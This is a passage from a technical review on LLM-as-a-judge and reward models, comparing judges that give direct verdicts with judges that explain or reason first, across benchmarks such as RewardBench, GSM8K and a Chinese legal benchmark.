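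Chen and colleagues then tried real models as discriminators. They gave each model one program at a time and asked whether it was correct. The program's score was the probability that the model's first token would be "Yes". This is a pointwise direct verdict, without comparison or explanation. Some versions also ran the program, gave it a score of zero if it failed, and showed the model the output. The table gives the final accuracy of re-ranking, then of tree search. Returning the generator's most probable program gave accuracies of 62.3, 16.0 and 39.4.

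| Discriminator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.3 / 56.2 | 18.0 / 14.0 | 47.0 / 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with program output | 67.0 / 66.0 | 22.3 / 22.7 | 47.6 / 51.0 |
| Perfect | 71.0 / 76.2 | 27.0 / 29.3 | 64.1 / 73.0 |

The program output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on Spider pairs from 67% to 90%, the level at which tree search began to outperform re-ranking in the simulation. With this discriminator, however, tree search scored one point lower than re-ranking. Reaching 90% on a fixed set of pairs wasn't enough, probably because the simulated errors were random and the real ones weren't. A real discriminator can repeatedly give high scores to the same kind of wrong program, and a search keeps generating new programs until one gets a high score. When a wrong partial program scored highly, the search usually kept building on it and explored little else.

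Tree search was also slow, taking 263 seconds per question on Bird with the improved GPT-3.5, compared with 18 seconds for re-ranking. Tree search's small lead on GSM8K was measured on only 100 problems and isn't statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time weren't accurate enough for tree search, but they left GPT-4 Turbo out of the search experiments because of its cost, even though it had judged 93.8% of their GSM8K pairs correctly. Subramanian's results show that by 2026 the strongest models were about as accurate on JudgeBench's harder pairs. The 90% threshold also comes from one generator and one kind of search, so it's a poor guide to whether a current system should search. The experiment is still useful for showing how much a better discriminator can help. On Spider, replacing a good discriminator with a perfect one added 10 points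 to tree search and 4 to re-ranking.

### Comparing steps in newer systems

Many search systems from 2025 and 2026 compare candidate steps but differ in how they turn comparisons into a choice. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses the same points rule as SWAP, but its judge compares every pair of candidate next steps, and the system keeps only the winner. The best and worst steps then become a training pair for the model. *BoostStep* (2025) keeps two partial solutions at a time, samples four next steps, and uses GPT-4o-mini's preferences between them to decide which two to keep.

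*TreeThink* (2026), a software library for finding mathematical proofs, includes a knockout tournament like the one Kawabata and Sugawara used. A knockout takes fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but the best of eight steps has to win three matches in a row to be chosen. A judge that is right 90% of the time in each match would choose the best step in 73% of tournaments.

Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, combined comparing with scoring. Their system operates a computer by clicking and typing, and its judge sees all the actions that follow from the same screen, together with the result of each. It then gives each action a number between −1 and 1. The formula is

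[V(v₁′), …, V(vₖ′)] = f( s, {(aⱼ, oⱼ′)} for j = 1, …, k, I ),

where s is the current state, aⱼ an action, oⱼ′ the screen it leads to, I the user's instruction and V(vⱼ′) the resulting score. Like Xiong and colleagues, Tang and colleagues distrust scores given to candidates separately, which small changes in wording can shift.

Joint judging has a drawback in tree search, which also has to choose between actions that follow from different screens and were scored in different calls. If all the actions after one screen are bad, the best of them might still get a high score because it looks good beside the others. The search also gives each earlier action the highest score below it, so one overly generous score can make it keep exploring a bad branch, much as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. *Agent Alpha* succeeded on about 77% of tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, but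 that result can't be credited to joint judging because it also introduced new ways of proposing actions, removing duplicates and exploring the tree.

A system can also compare during training and score during the search, as GRACE did in 2023. *MedCoast* (2026), which answers biomedical questions, trains a process reward model on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution. The label for each step k comes from

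y(k) = α · C(k) + (1 − α) · P(k).

C is the share of finished solutions below the step that are correct, and P is the step's depth divided by the depth of the nearest correct solution below it (zero if there is none). Suppose two steps are both at depth 2. Three of the first step's four solutions are correct, and the nearest correct one is at depth 4, so C is 0.75 and P is 0.5. One of the second step's four solutions is correct, at depth 3, so C is 0.25 and P is 0.67. With α = 0.5, the first step scores higher, 0.63 to 0.46. With α = 0.1, the second does, 0.63 to 0.53. The step labeled "better" in a training pair can therefore be less likely to succeed but closer to an answer. A written comparison could describe that trade-off, while the reward model has to reduce it to one number.

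*TreeThink* comes closest to the setup that could separate these effects. It offers a judge that scores each proof step and a tournament judge that compares steps, so a researcher can switch between them while keeping the same generator and search. Running the tournament once with direct verdicts and once with a written comparison before each verdict would test the effect of the explanation alone.

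## Trained judges with and without explanations

Outside search systems, several teams have trained pairs of judges on the same base model and labels, one that answers directly and one that explains first. Ye and colleagues and Mahan and colleagues found that explaining helped mainly when the training data was misleading or the problems were unfamiliar. Later experiments measured the effect separately for each subject.

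### Reward Reasoning Models

Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Reasoning Model*, trained judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters that reason at length about two answers and then must pick one. RM-R1 was first trained to imitate explanations from Claude and o3, but Guo and colleagues went straight to reinforcement learning, without giving their judges written comparisons to imitate.

The judge writes several explanations for each pair, and as with RM-R1, the reward depends only on the choice each explanation ends in. If the judge learns to redo calculations before choosing, that is only because explanations that redo them end in the right choice more often.

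The training set had about 420,000 pairs. They included 80,000 from Skywork, 80,000 that GPT-4o had labelled, and 180,000 built from questions with checkable answers, where one answer was right and the other wrong. The 7-billion-parameter judge was trained without this last group.

For comparison, the team built DirectJudge, which uses the same base models, training data and inputs but gives its choice immediately. The table shows percent accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench and percent agreement with people on PandaLM. PandaLM is a test with human-written answers that people had compared on qualities such as clarity and formality. The "vote" columns show results for the majority choice across 16 explanations.

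| | 7B direct | 7B explaining | 7B vote | 32B direct | 32B explaining | 32B vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 92.1 | 96.1 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 89.5 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 90.9 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| RewardBench average | 80.2 | 82.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 91.9 |
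| PandaLM | 70.3 | 72.9 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 80.2 |

The gains on RewardBench are concentrated in reasoning, which here means maths and code. Explaining first removed about half of the errors there for the smaller judge (7 billion parameters) and four fifths for the larger one (32 billion). It lowered average accuracy on the other three parts by 0.8 points for the smaller judge and 1.4 points for the larger. The overall averages don't show these losses because the gain in reasoning outweighs them.

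On the PandaLM test, which is mostly not about maths, the judges' agreement with people rose by 2.6 and 2.1 points with explanations, so explaining can help outside reasoning problems too. But these gains are small, at most a third as large as those on reasoning problems.

The vote columns help explain the losses. In ordinary chat at 32 billion parameters, the vote brought the explaining judge level with the direct one, so the problem was probably committing to a single explanation. But the vote recovered only 0.3 of the 4 lost points in hard chat at the same size, and only 0.6 of 4.8 in safety at 7 billion. In those cases, the explanations seem to lead the judge to the wrong choice fairly consistently.

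### How fair the comparison is

This is one of the better-controlled tests of explaining because the judges share the same data, base models and inputs. The explaining judge also uses far more tokens for each choice, but explaining requires extra tokens, and a direct judge has no obvious way to use the same number.

The choice of base model is a bigger problem. Both judges started from Qwen models already trained to reason at length on examples from DeepSeek-R1. The explaining judge could make full use of that training, but DirectJudge had to answer without the long reasoning. A direct judge built on a model not trained this way might have done better, so the 7- and 10-point gaps in reasoning may be somewhat too large. The explaining judge also relied indirectly on a teacher. It had no written comparisons to copy, but its base model had learned to reason from a much stronger model.

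Skywork pairs made up well over half of the training mix, and Chen and colleagues had found that part of a Skywork release contained a marker that gave away the rejected answer. If Guo and colleagues left the marked pairs in, those pairs may have harmed DirectJudge more. When length gave away the better answer, it harmed Con-J's choice-only version more than the version that wrote explanations.

Guo and colleagues also limited how much reasoning the judge could write before it had to choose. Accuracy on RewardBench rose as the limit increased for judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This supports the idea that the written reasoning helps the judge choose correctly. However, a judge trained to write long reasoning may do badly when its reasoning is cut short, even if a judge trained for short answers would not.

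Training on verdicts alone also changed the judge's explanations. Guo and colleagues searched them for words associated with different kinds of reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively". Words associated with comparing options appeared in 90% of the trained 32-billion-parameter judge's explanations, up from 85% for its base model. Those associated with rechecking earlier steps rose from 53% to 63%, and those associated with breaking down the problem fell from 17% to 8%. Word searches are a crude measure, but these results suggest that a judge can learn to compare options slightly more often without example comparisons to copy.

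The team's best-of-N results, in which the judges picked from 32 answers, show that the judges are good at choosing. The results don't include DirectJudge, so they don't show how much explaining contributes.

### A written check of one answer

Guo and colleagues' judges always saw two answers together. To find out whether explaining helps without comparing, a judge has to read one answer at a time, as in an older experiment by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*. (This is not the team that studied snowballing errors.)

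Their direct verifier reads a problem and one solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score for the solution is the probability that the next token is "Yes". The explaining verifier first writes a step-by-step check and then answers the same question. Since the checks vary, it writes 32 of them and averages the results:

score = (1/32) · Σ P(Yes | problem, solution, checkᵢ).

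Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training checks for school maths. Zhang and colleagues worried that filtering alone would let through too many lucky guesses, so they gave Gemini a reference solution with the correct answer to the same problem and asked it to use that to find any wrong step in the one it was checking. They kept a check only if its verdict matched the answer key. If most of the checks for a solution disagreed with the key, they dropped all of that solution's checks, since the solution might have reached the right answer by bad reasoning or the key might have marked it wrongly. They then deleted the reference solution from the training examples.

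This differs from revealing the label, because the writer still has to locate the error. It also affected the trained verifier, which has no reference solution but often writes "Expected Answer" after a step and fills in what the step should have been, so in effect it has learned to solve the problem again as it reads.

The verifiers were Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and for maths they trained only on school problems. The table compares a scalar reward model with the verifier that writes explanations, both choosing among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. The scalar model's GSM8K score comes from the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and was read from a chart.

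| Test | One answer | Scalar reward model | Written checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 73 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| Elementary maths | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school maths | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College maths | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The direct verifier did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, so replacing a score with the word "Yes" changed little, and most of the improvement came with the written check. On the four tests below GSM8K, the gain grew with difficulty, from half a point in elementary maths to 3.5 points in abstract algebra. On MATH, which the verifiers also weren't trained on, the verifier that wrote explanations needed about 5 solutions per problem to match the scalar model's result with 32.

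The judges share base models, problems and right-or-wrong labels, but the one that explains is also trained on text from a stronger model, Gemini, and runs 32 checks for each judgment. The extra checks aren't essential, since even one was enough to beat the scalar model in college maths. The effect of Gemini's text is harder to separate out. Gemini did worse as a judge, also with 32 checks, than the Gemma verifiers trained on its text, so they weren't just reproducing its judgment. But Gemini was given correct solutions when it wrote the training checks and not when it acted as a judge.

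Two simpler tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, didn't require the stronger teacher. A short program generated perfect checks, and a two-billion-parameter verifier learned from them. On lists longer than any in its training, it chose nearly as well as a perfect verifier. Explaining can help a lot when the judge learns a reliable procedure, but few real judging tasks have one.

The written checks for maths were less reliable. In one problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of the time went on editing. The solution divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. The scalar model scored it 0.84. The verifier's check corrects the 90 minutes to 1.5 hours and the answer to 20%, but it also marks the previous step as wrong, although that step correctly gives the total as 7.5 hours. The average score over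 all the checks was 0.25, so some checks probably accepted the wrong answer.

### Beyond maths

The survey gives results from only two teams that compared scalar and text-writing judges on the same base model. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later reported a broader comparison on multiple-choice questions from 14 domains, with further tests in science, medicine and law. The team trained four kinds of verifier on shared base models. Two output only numbers, with one kind scoring the whole solution and the other scoring each step. The other two write a check of the whole solution or of each step. All four judge one solution at a time.

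The written check of the whole solution was the most reliable of the four and brought significant gains in every domain tested, so explaining can help well outside maths, at least where questions have a right answer. As in the older experiment, the explaining verifiers also had other advantages. They were trained on checks by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and averaged 10 checks for each solution.

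Written checks of each step were not competitive outside maths. The verifier stops at the first step it judges wrong, so it fails a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it. Longer solutions also give it more chances to reject a sound step. Another problem is the filter, which keeps a training check only if its verdicts also match the step labels. In maths, where people provided the labels, this left about as many training checks as filtering on the whole solution did (35,666 and 34,286). In the wider set, where another model provided them, it left 94,156 compared with 171,780, and Lee and colleagues found that the filter had badly distorted the mix of solution lengths. These results don't apply directly to SWAP's discriminator, which chooses between alternative next steps, but they show that more detailed explanations can make a judge worse when the labels are unreliable.

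Fiction should be a harder case for explaining, because a judge usually can't find one decisive error in a story. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to choose between two stories written for the same prompt. They used Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a direct judge and an explaining judge at each size. The explaining judge was more accurate at every size.

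However, the labels in this test came from another model. Raychev and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on stories ranked by Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The smaller judges then learned to predict that judge's choices, which are probably more regular than people's tastes. The gap between the two versions could come from the training method, because the direct judges learned to imitate the right choice while the explaining judges learned through reinforcement learning.

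The judge's accuracy depended on the training method. An untrained four-billion-parameter judge that explained its choices was right 60.0% of the time. Training on its own filtered explanations raised this to 60.7%, copying explanations from a 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. If the team had used only imitation, the direct judge might well have been more accurate than the one that explained its choices. Raychev and colleagues also cite earlier work on the same collection of stories in which written reasoning could reduce accuracy.

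Results on long answers divide by subject as they do on RewardBench. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), scalar models led overall, but most of them scored only about 70% on maths reasoning, where text-generating judges did better. The judges had different base models, so the gap can't be attributed to the generated text alone. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a judge that combines both approaches by giving its verdict in the first token and reasoning in writing only when its confidence is low.

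### A second pass over chosen issues

A judge can write a long explanation and still give too little attention to the point that matters. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this judgment diffusion in *Think Twice*. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences written by Guo and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge by topic. When the judge compared programs, only about a quarter of its text dealt with whether the code worked. The rest covered matters such as clarity and relevance.

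The judge Branch-and-Rethink works in two turns. In the first, it picks one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as factual accuracy, logical reasoning or safety, and notes possible problems in each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those notes and chooses one according to an order of priorities. For factual and technical questions, correctness comes before method, and method before presentation. For creative questions, what the user wanted comes first.

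Reinforcement learning trains both turns with a reward based on the final choice and a large penalty for breaking the required format. The base models are the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB for the full judge and several variants.

| Version | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full two-turn judge | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Both turns merged into one | 81.6 | 83.3 |
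| Two turns, without choosing issues first | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| First turn only | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Full judge, trained without format checks | 82.1 | 83.3 |

Splitting the explanation into two turns raised accuracy by about one point. The one-turn and two-turn judges have the same base model and training data, but the two-turn judge can write more before choosing. Rereading alone doesn't explain the gain, because a judge that read the outputs a second time without first choosing issues did slightly worse than the one-turn judge. Training 14-billion-parameter versions with three or four turns also lowered accuracy, and Jiao and colleagues suspect that the extra turns led the judge to invent errors.

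This comparison doesn't include a direct judge, though the last row of the table comes closest. Without format checks, the judge at least sometimes skipped the intended reasoning and gave little more than its answer, yet average accuracy fell by less than a point. Jiao and colleagues don't report how often it did this, so the row can't replace a test of a direct judge. Still, the small drop is a reason to doubt that every part of a long, structured explanation contributes to the choice.

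The format is only partly contrastive. The judge sees both answers, and the first prompt includes an instruction to compare them, but each turn contains a separate analysis of each answer. Jiao and colleagues didn't test whether writing directly about the differences would work better.

### Separating the explainer from the judge

When one model both explains and chooses, an early mistake in the explanation can determine its choice. *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ESFP-RM, a system that splits these jobs between two models. An explainer model reads a prompt and one answer, then writes two short arguments, one that the answer is good and one that it is bad. A second model reads each argument and fills in a blank with "Yes" or "No".

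The second model is BERT or DeBERTa, which are masked language models. They learn by filling in missing words and can use the text on both sides of the blank, whereas an ordinary language model uses only what came before. For a prompt p and answer a, the final score is

r(p, a) = max over y in {Yes, No} of P(blank = "Yes" | p, a, e_y),

where e_y is the case for verdict y. If the probability of "Yes" is 0.8 after reading the case for the answer and 0.3 after reading the case against it, the score is 0.8. The rule is oddly generous. A convincing objection can't bring the score below what the defence achieved, so a persuasive defence of a bad answer would go unchallenged.

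Ning and colleagues tested four base models with and without explanations. The table gives average accuracy on pairs from RMB and from SHP, a collection of preferences from online discussions. Guessing would give 50%.

| Base model | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| BERT-large | 50.6 | 60.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 54.5 | 61.1 |

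Ning and colleagues conclude that masked models make better use of explanations. The results fit that conclusion, but BERT started at chance and had more room to improve. It also gained help from an OPT model trained on far more text. For the two ordinary language models, explanations added only 1.2 to 1.5 points, about enough to match scalar reward models built on the same bases (57.6 and 58.7). On the SHP pairs alone, explanations changed their accuracy by less than half a point, and none of the eight versions got above 54%.

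The team tried explainers from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, after which better explanations helped little. The team sees this as a sign of robustness. It may also mean that the masked model mainly benefits from having relevant words to read. A reversal test like the one by Paranjape and colleagues, with the two cases swapped, would show how much the arguments themselves matter.

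## The same judge prompted with and without an explanation

Training changes a judge in several ways at once. A simpler test keeps the same judge and changes only the prompt, or turns its thinking mode on and off. These experiments are easy to run, but their results conflict.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran an early comparison of judging prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 compared two weaker models' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, for 20 judgments. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. With a chain-of-thought prompt, which told it to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers, it made this mistake in 6. In a third version, GPT-4 first solved each problem in a separate call, without seeing the answers, then judged with its own solution as a reference, and it made the mistake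 in 3.

The default prompt already asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so the drop from 14 to 6 doesn't isolate the effect of explaining first. The new prompt changed the subject of GPT-4's writing from the quality of the answers to the solution of the problem. Solving the problem in a separate call may have helped further, because GPT-4 often repeated the candidates' mistakes when it could see their answers. With only 20 judgments, though, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance.

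### Reading the judge's probabilities

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 9 gives each score a probability. Most systems use only the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, so A wins if the system compares averages.

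Wang and colleagues tested both ways of reading the verdict on RewardBench and on 1,132 MT-Bench pairs where all the human raters agreed. The judges were GPT-4o and three models with seven or eight billion parameters each. Each judge scored each answer alone, scored both answers in one prompt, and, in a third format, named the better answer. In each format, it either gave its verdict immediately or wrote a brief explanation first. A tie counted as half a point.

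The table gives percent accuracy on RewardBench when the verdict is an average over the probabilities. Each cell shows accuracy with an explanation, then without one.

| Judge | Scoring each alone | Scoring both together | Naming the better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 / 88.0 | 87.1 / 87.6 | 88.6 / 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 / 79.3 | 72.1 / 76.8 | 74.2 / 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8 / 72.1 | 68.1 / 71.0 | 63.9 / 59.1 |
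| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6 / 75.2 | 70.5 / 70.8 | 69.7 / 48.8 |

In both scoring formats, every judge did better without an explanation. Counting the four parts of RewardBench and MT-Bench separately, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons, although many of the differences for GPT-4o were too small to be significant. The maths and code results are the most surprising, since explaining should help most there. All eight comparisons on RewardBench's reasoning pairs favoured no explanation. When Llama scored each answer alone, dropping the explanation raised its accuracy on these pairs from 70.2% to 81.9%.

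Much of this advantage depends on averaging. When judges scored answers one at a time, dropping the explanation added a mean of 6.5 points if the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, but only 1.4 if they took the most likely score. Ties account for most of the difference. Without an explanation, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the averaged scores picked the better answer in 69% of those. Since a tie already counts as half correct, breaking these ties is worth about 0.35 × (69 − 50), or 6.7 points. The measured gain from averaging was 7.1 points, which raised Llama's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%.

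Explaining first narrows a judge's distribution over possible judgments, which Wang and colleagues call sharpening, and so leaves less information in that distribution to use. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score for a RewardBench answer averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Llama's fell from 0.8 to 0.5. When GPT-4o named the better answer after explaining, it put almost all its probability on one answer in nearly every comparison. The narrowing appeared for both models in all three formats and on both benchmarks.

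Narrowing can't be the whole reason for the lower accuracy, though. Llama's distribution also narrowed when it was asked to name the better answer, and the explanation raised its accuracy on that task by 5.6 points.

### Scoring answers or choosing between them

All three smaller judges needed the explanation to choose between two answers, but GPT-4o did not. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers demands more of a small model than scoring one, so the reasoning it gains from the explanation outweighs the information it loses. Consistent with this, the smaller judges managed without an explanation when they scored both answers together, a format in which writing each score serves as a small intermediate step.

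Prometheus 2's results probably overstate the benefit of writing an explanation. The model was trained to judge using examples of written feedback, and without an explanation it chose the better MT-Bench answer only 33.4% of the time, well below chance. Asking for only a verdict seems to have made it fail as a judge, so part of its large gain from explaining may come from returning to the kind of output it was trained to write.

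Extra text can also make a strong model less accurate. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank six or seven answers, either directly or after stating its preference for every pair. Direct ranking was more accurate on both RM-Bench (69.9% against 62.4%) and MT-Bench (86.8% against 83.7%). But the intermediate text contained only preferences, so the experiment did not test the effect of writing reasons.

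Wang and colleagues used one explanation prompt per format, asked for brief explanations and sampled only one for each verdict. Their results therefore provide little evidence about judges that reason at length, solve the problem themselves or average over several explanations.

### Switching on a thinking mode

Jayarao and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with even smaller models. They had three Qwen 3 models pick the better answer in each RewardBench pair, with thinking mode off and on. Each cell gives percent accuracy with thinking off, then on.

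| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 64.0 / 83.0 | 44.5 / 46.6 | 47.8 / 48.1 | 51.5 / 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 / 93.0 | 46.6 / 60.1 | 71.6 / 71.7 | 65.8 / 86.9 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 / 96.1 | 60.1 / 78.8 | 84.2 / 87.7 | 77.1 / 96.1 |

Thinking improved the largest model's accuracy by 10.5 points on average. It corrected 16.6% of the model's verdicts on reasoning pairs and made 1.7% wrong, while on hard chat pairs it corrected 22.5% and made 4.0% wrong. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement, since combining several non-thinking verdicts, which took three times the computation of one, added at most 1.6 points in any category. Thinking also helped in other languages, raising the four-billion-parameter model's average from 75.6% to 84.5% on a fifth of the pairs from a multilingual version of RewardBench.

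Safety was an exception. With thinking off, a written rubric raised the largest model to 95.3%, compared with the 87.7% it reached by thinking. However, Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, and the one for dangerous requests defines refusal as the correct behaviour. That rubric gives the judge much of the labelling rule, so the comparison doesn't show that rubrics are generally better than reasoning.

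The judges probably wrote some text even with thinking off. For the largest model, writing took 18–30% as much computation as reading the prompt. In the formula Jayarao and colleagues used, computation for both is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the judge wrote about 18 to 30 tokens for every 100 it read. A bare verdict would take only a few tokens. On reasoning pairs with thinking on, the judge wrote about twice as many tokens as it read. The experiment therefore seems to compare a short text with a long one, and can't show how well the judges would have done by giving a verdict directly.

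In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects with stronger models. Their benchmark has 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. They tested each pair in both orders. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.18 | 86.85 | +0.67 |
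| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.34 | 82.95 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.97 | 77.84 | +0.87 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.60 | 75.69 | −0.91 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.14 | 74.87 | +1.73 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually helps, but a change of 0.67 points amounts to about nine pairs. The effect also varied by task. Thinking slightly helped all five judges on questions of legal knowledge, but it helped two and hurt three on tasks that required reading and reorganising legal texts.

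Huang and colleagues prompted the judges to write a comparison and a short explanation before the verdict even with thinking off, which may have left little for thinking to add. They also capped most models' output at 4,096 tokens, which could have cut off some long reasoning. The strongest judge also had limited room to improve, since human annotators agreed with each other only about 80% of the time in a double-blind check on a small sample.

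Many errors probably came from missing knowledge. Giving the judge a reference answer raised Qwen3 14B from 77.8% to 86.1% and GPT-5.2 from 80.5% to 88.7%. Longer reasoning can't recover the wording of a statute that the model hasn't learned. Having the judge write its own rubric before comparing gave mixed results and lowered Kimi K2.5 by nearly nine points. Huang and colleagues suggest that these rubrics were too generic, listing criteria such as clarity and completeness instead of the legal issue that separated the answers.

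### Does explaining make verdicts more consistent?

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 judges' verdicts when they are asked for an explanation and when they are told to give only the verdict, measuring consistency instead of accuracy. For each of 650 questions, the judge compared every pair among six answers in both orders and could declare a tie. The easy set has answers from six models of very different strength, while all the answers in the hard set come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

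For seven of the judges, the table shows the percentage of pairs on which swapping the answers produced a contradictory verdict, so lower is better. Each cell gives the percentage with an explanation, then the percentage without one.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 / 8.2 | 25.0 / 24.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 / 15.2 | 43.6 / 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 / 12.9 | 46.7 / 34.9 |
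| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 / 15.2 | 50.2 / 41.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2 / 18.0 | 41.3 / 64.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6 / 12.9 | 38.8 / 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 / 36.4 | 57.3 / 62.5 |

Writing an explanation made 10 of the 13 judges more consistent on the easy set but only 7 on the hard set. Feng and colleagues describe this as a difference between weak judges, which need the explanation, and strong ones, which don't. But the judges fit this pattern only loosely. Dropping the explanation barely affected Qwen3 4B but made its larger relative much less consistent, and GPT-4o mini became more consistent without one.

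How close the answers are seems to matter at least as much. On maths questions, explaining made 12 of the 13 judges more consistent in the easy set but only 4 in the hard set. A judge is likely to find an obvious error each time it writes an explanation, but when six answers from the same model differ only slightly, it can focus on different details each time and reach opposite verdicts.

A second experiment supports this account. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, which reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16.1%. Part of the inconsistency therefore came from criteria that changed between comparisons. People also had trouble with the hard set, contradicting each other 33% of the time when different annotators judged the two orders of a pair.

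Consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy in a test of explanations. A judge that always declared a tie, or always chose the longer answer, would never contradict itself. More consistent judges tended to be more accurate on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but that correlation is across different judges and doesn't show that a prompt that makes one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate. The direct condition is also doubtful for DeepSeek-R1, because the model probably still reasoned before answering.

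Other tests of consistency had mixed results. Jayarao and colleagues reported that Qwen3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on 91.3% of pairs with thinking, up from 83.4% without it. Wang and colleagues found that brief explanations made severe position bias more common.

### Why the results disagree

The four main experiments change different things, so some of the conflict is only apparent.

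| Experiment | Less text | More text | Judge's task | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Verdict only | Brief explanation | Scoring or choosing | Accuracy |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Thinking off, probably some text | Thinking on | Choosing | Accuracy |
| Feng and colleagues | Verdict only | Requested explanation | Choosing, with ties allowed | Consistency |
| Huang and colleagues | Short explanation, thinking off | The same prompt, thinking on | Choosing | Accuracy |

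Much of the gap between the first two rows comes from differences in the judge's task and in how its verdict was read. Jayarao and colleagues had the judge name the better answer and used the verdict it wrote. When Wang and colleagues tested the most similar setup, an explanation raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 58.9% to 68.9%. That 10.0-point gain is close to the 10.5 points that Qwen3 4B gained from thinking. The gains on reasoning pairs are also close, at 19.8 and 19.0 points. Explaining appears to be harmful mainly when the judge scores answers and the researchers average over its probabilities.

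Averaging can also partly replace an explanation. When Llama chose between answers without explaining, averaging raised its accuracy from 58.9% to 68.6%, almost exactly the accuracy it reached with an explanation and no averaging. Using both gave 74.2%. But Llama was most accurate, at 79.3%, when it scored each answer separately without explaining and Wang and colleagues averaged the scores. Jayarao and colleagues didn't try averaging, so averaging without thinking might provide part of the benefit they found.

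Model strength has a less consistent effect. Explaining first made GPT-4o less accurate in choosing between answers but made the smaller judges more accurate, which suggests that strong judges need an explanation less. Yet in hard chat, the gain from thinking grew with model size, from 2 points at 0.6 billion parameters to nearly 19 at 4 billion. A very small model may not reason well enough to benefit. Strong models can still benefit on difficult pairs, as GPT-5.6 did on JudgeBench. The judge's strength relative to the difficulty of the pair probably predicts the benefit better than its strength alone.

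The subject matters too, but it can't explain the conflict by itself. On the same RewardBench reasoning pairs, Qwen3 4B gained 19 points with thinking, while Llama lost nearly 12 points when it explained its scores. The two results differ in model, format, reading method and length of text.

The effect of length should be tested separately, because a brief explanation may commit a judge to its first impression, while longer reasoning gives it room to solve the problem and correct itself. Both results could then be right, with a brief explanation worse than none and long reasoning better than either. The test would require running one model with no text, a brief explanation and long reasoning, and reading its verdicts in both ways, which none of the four experiments did.

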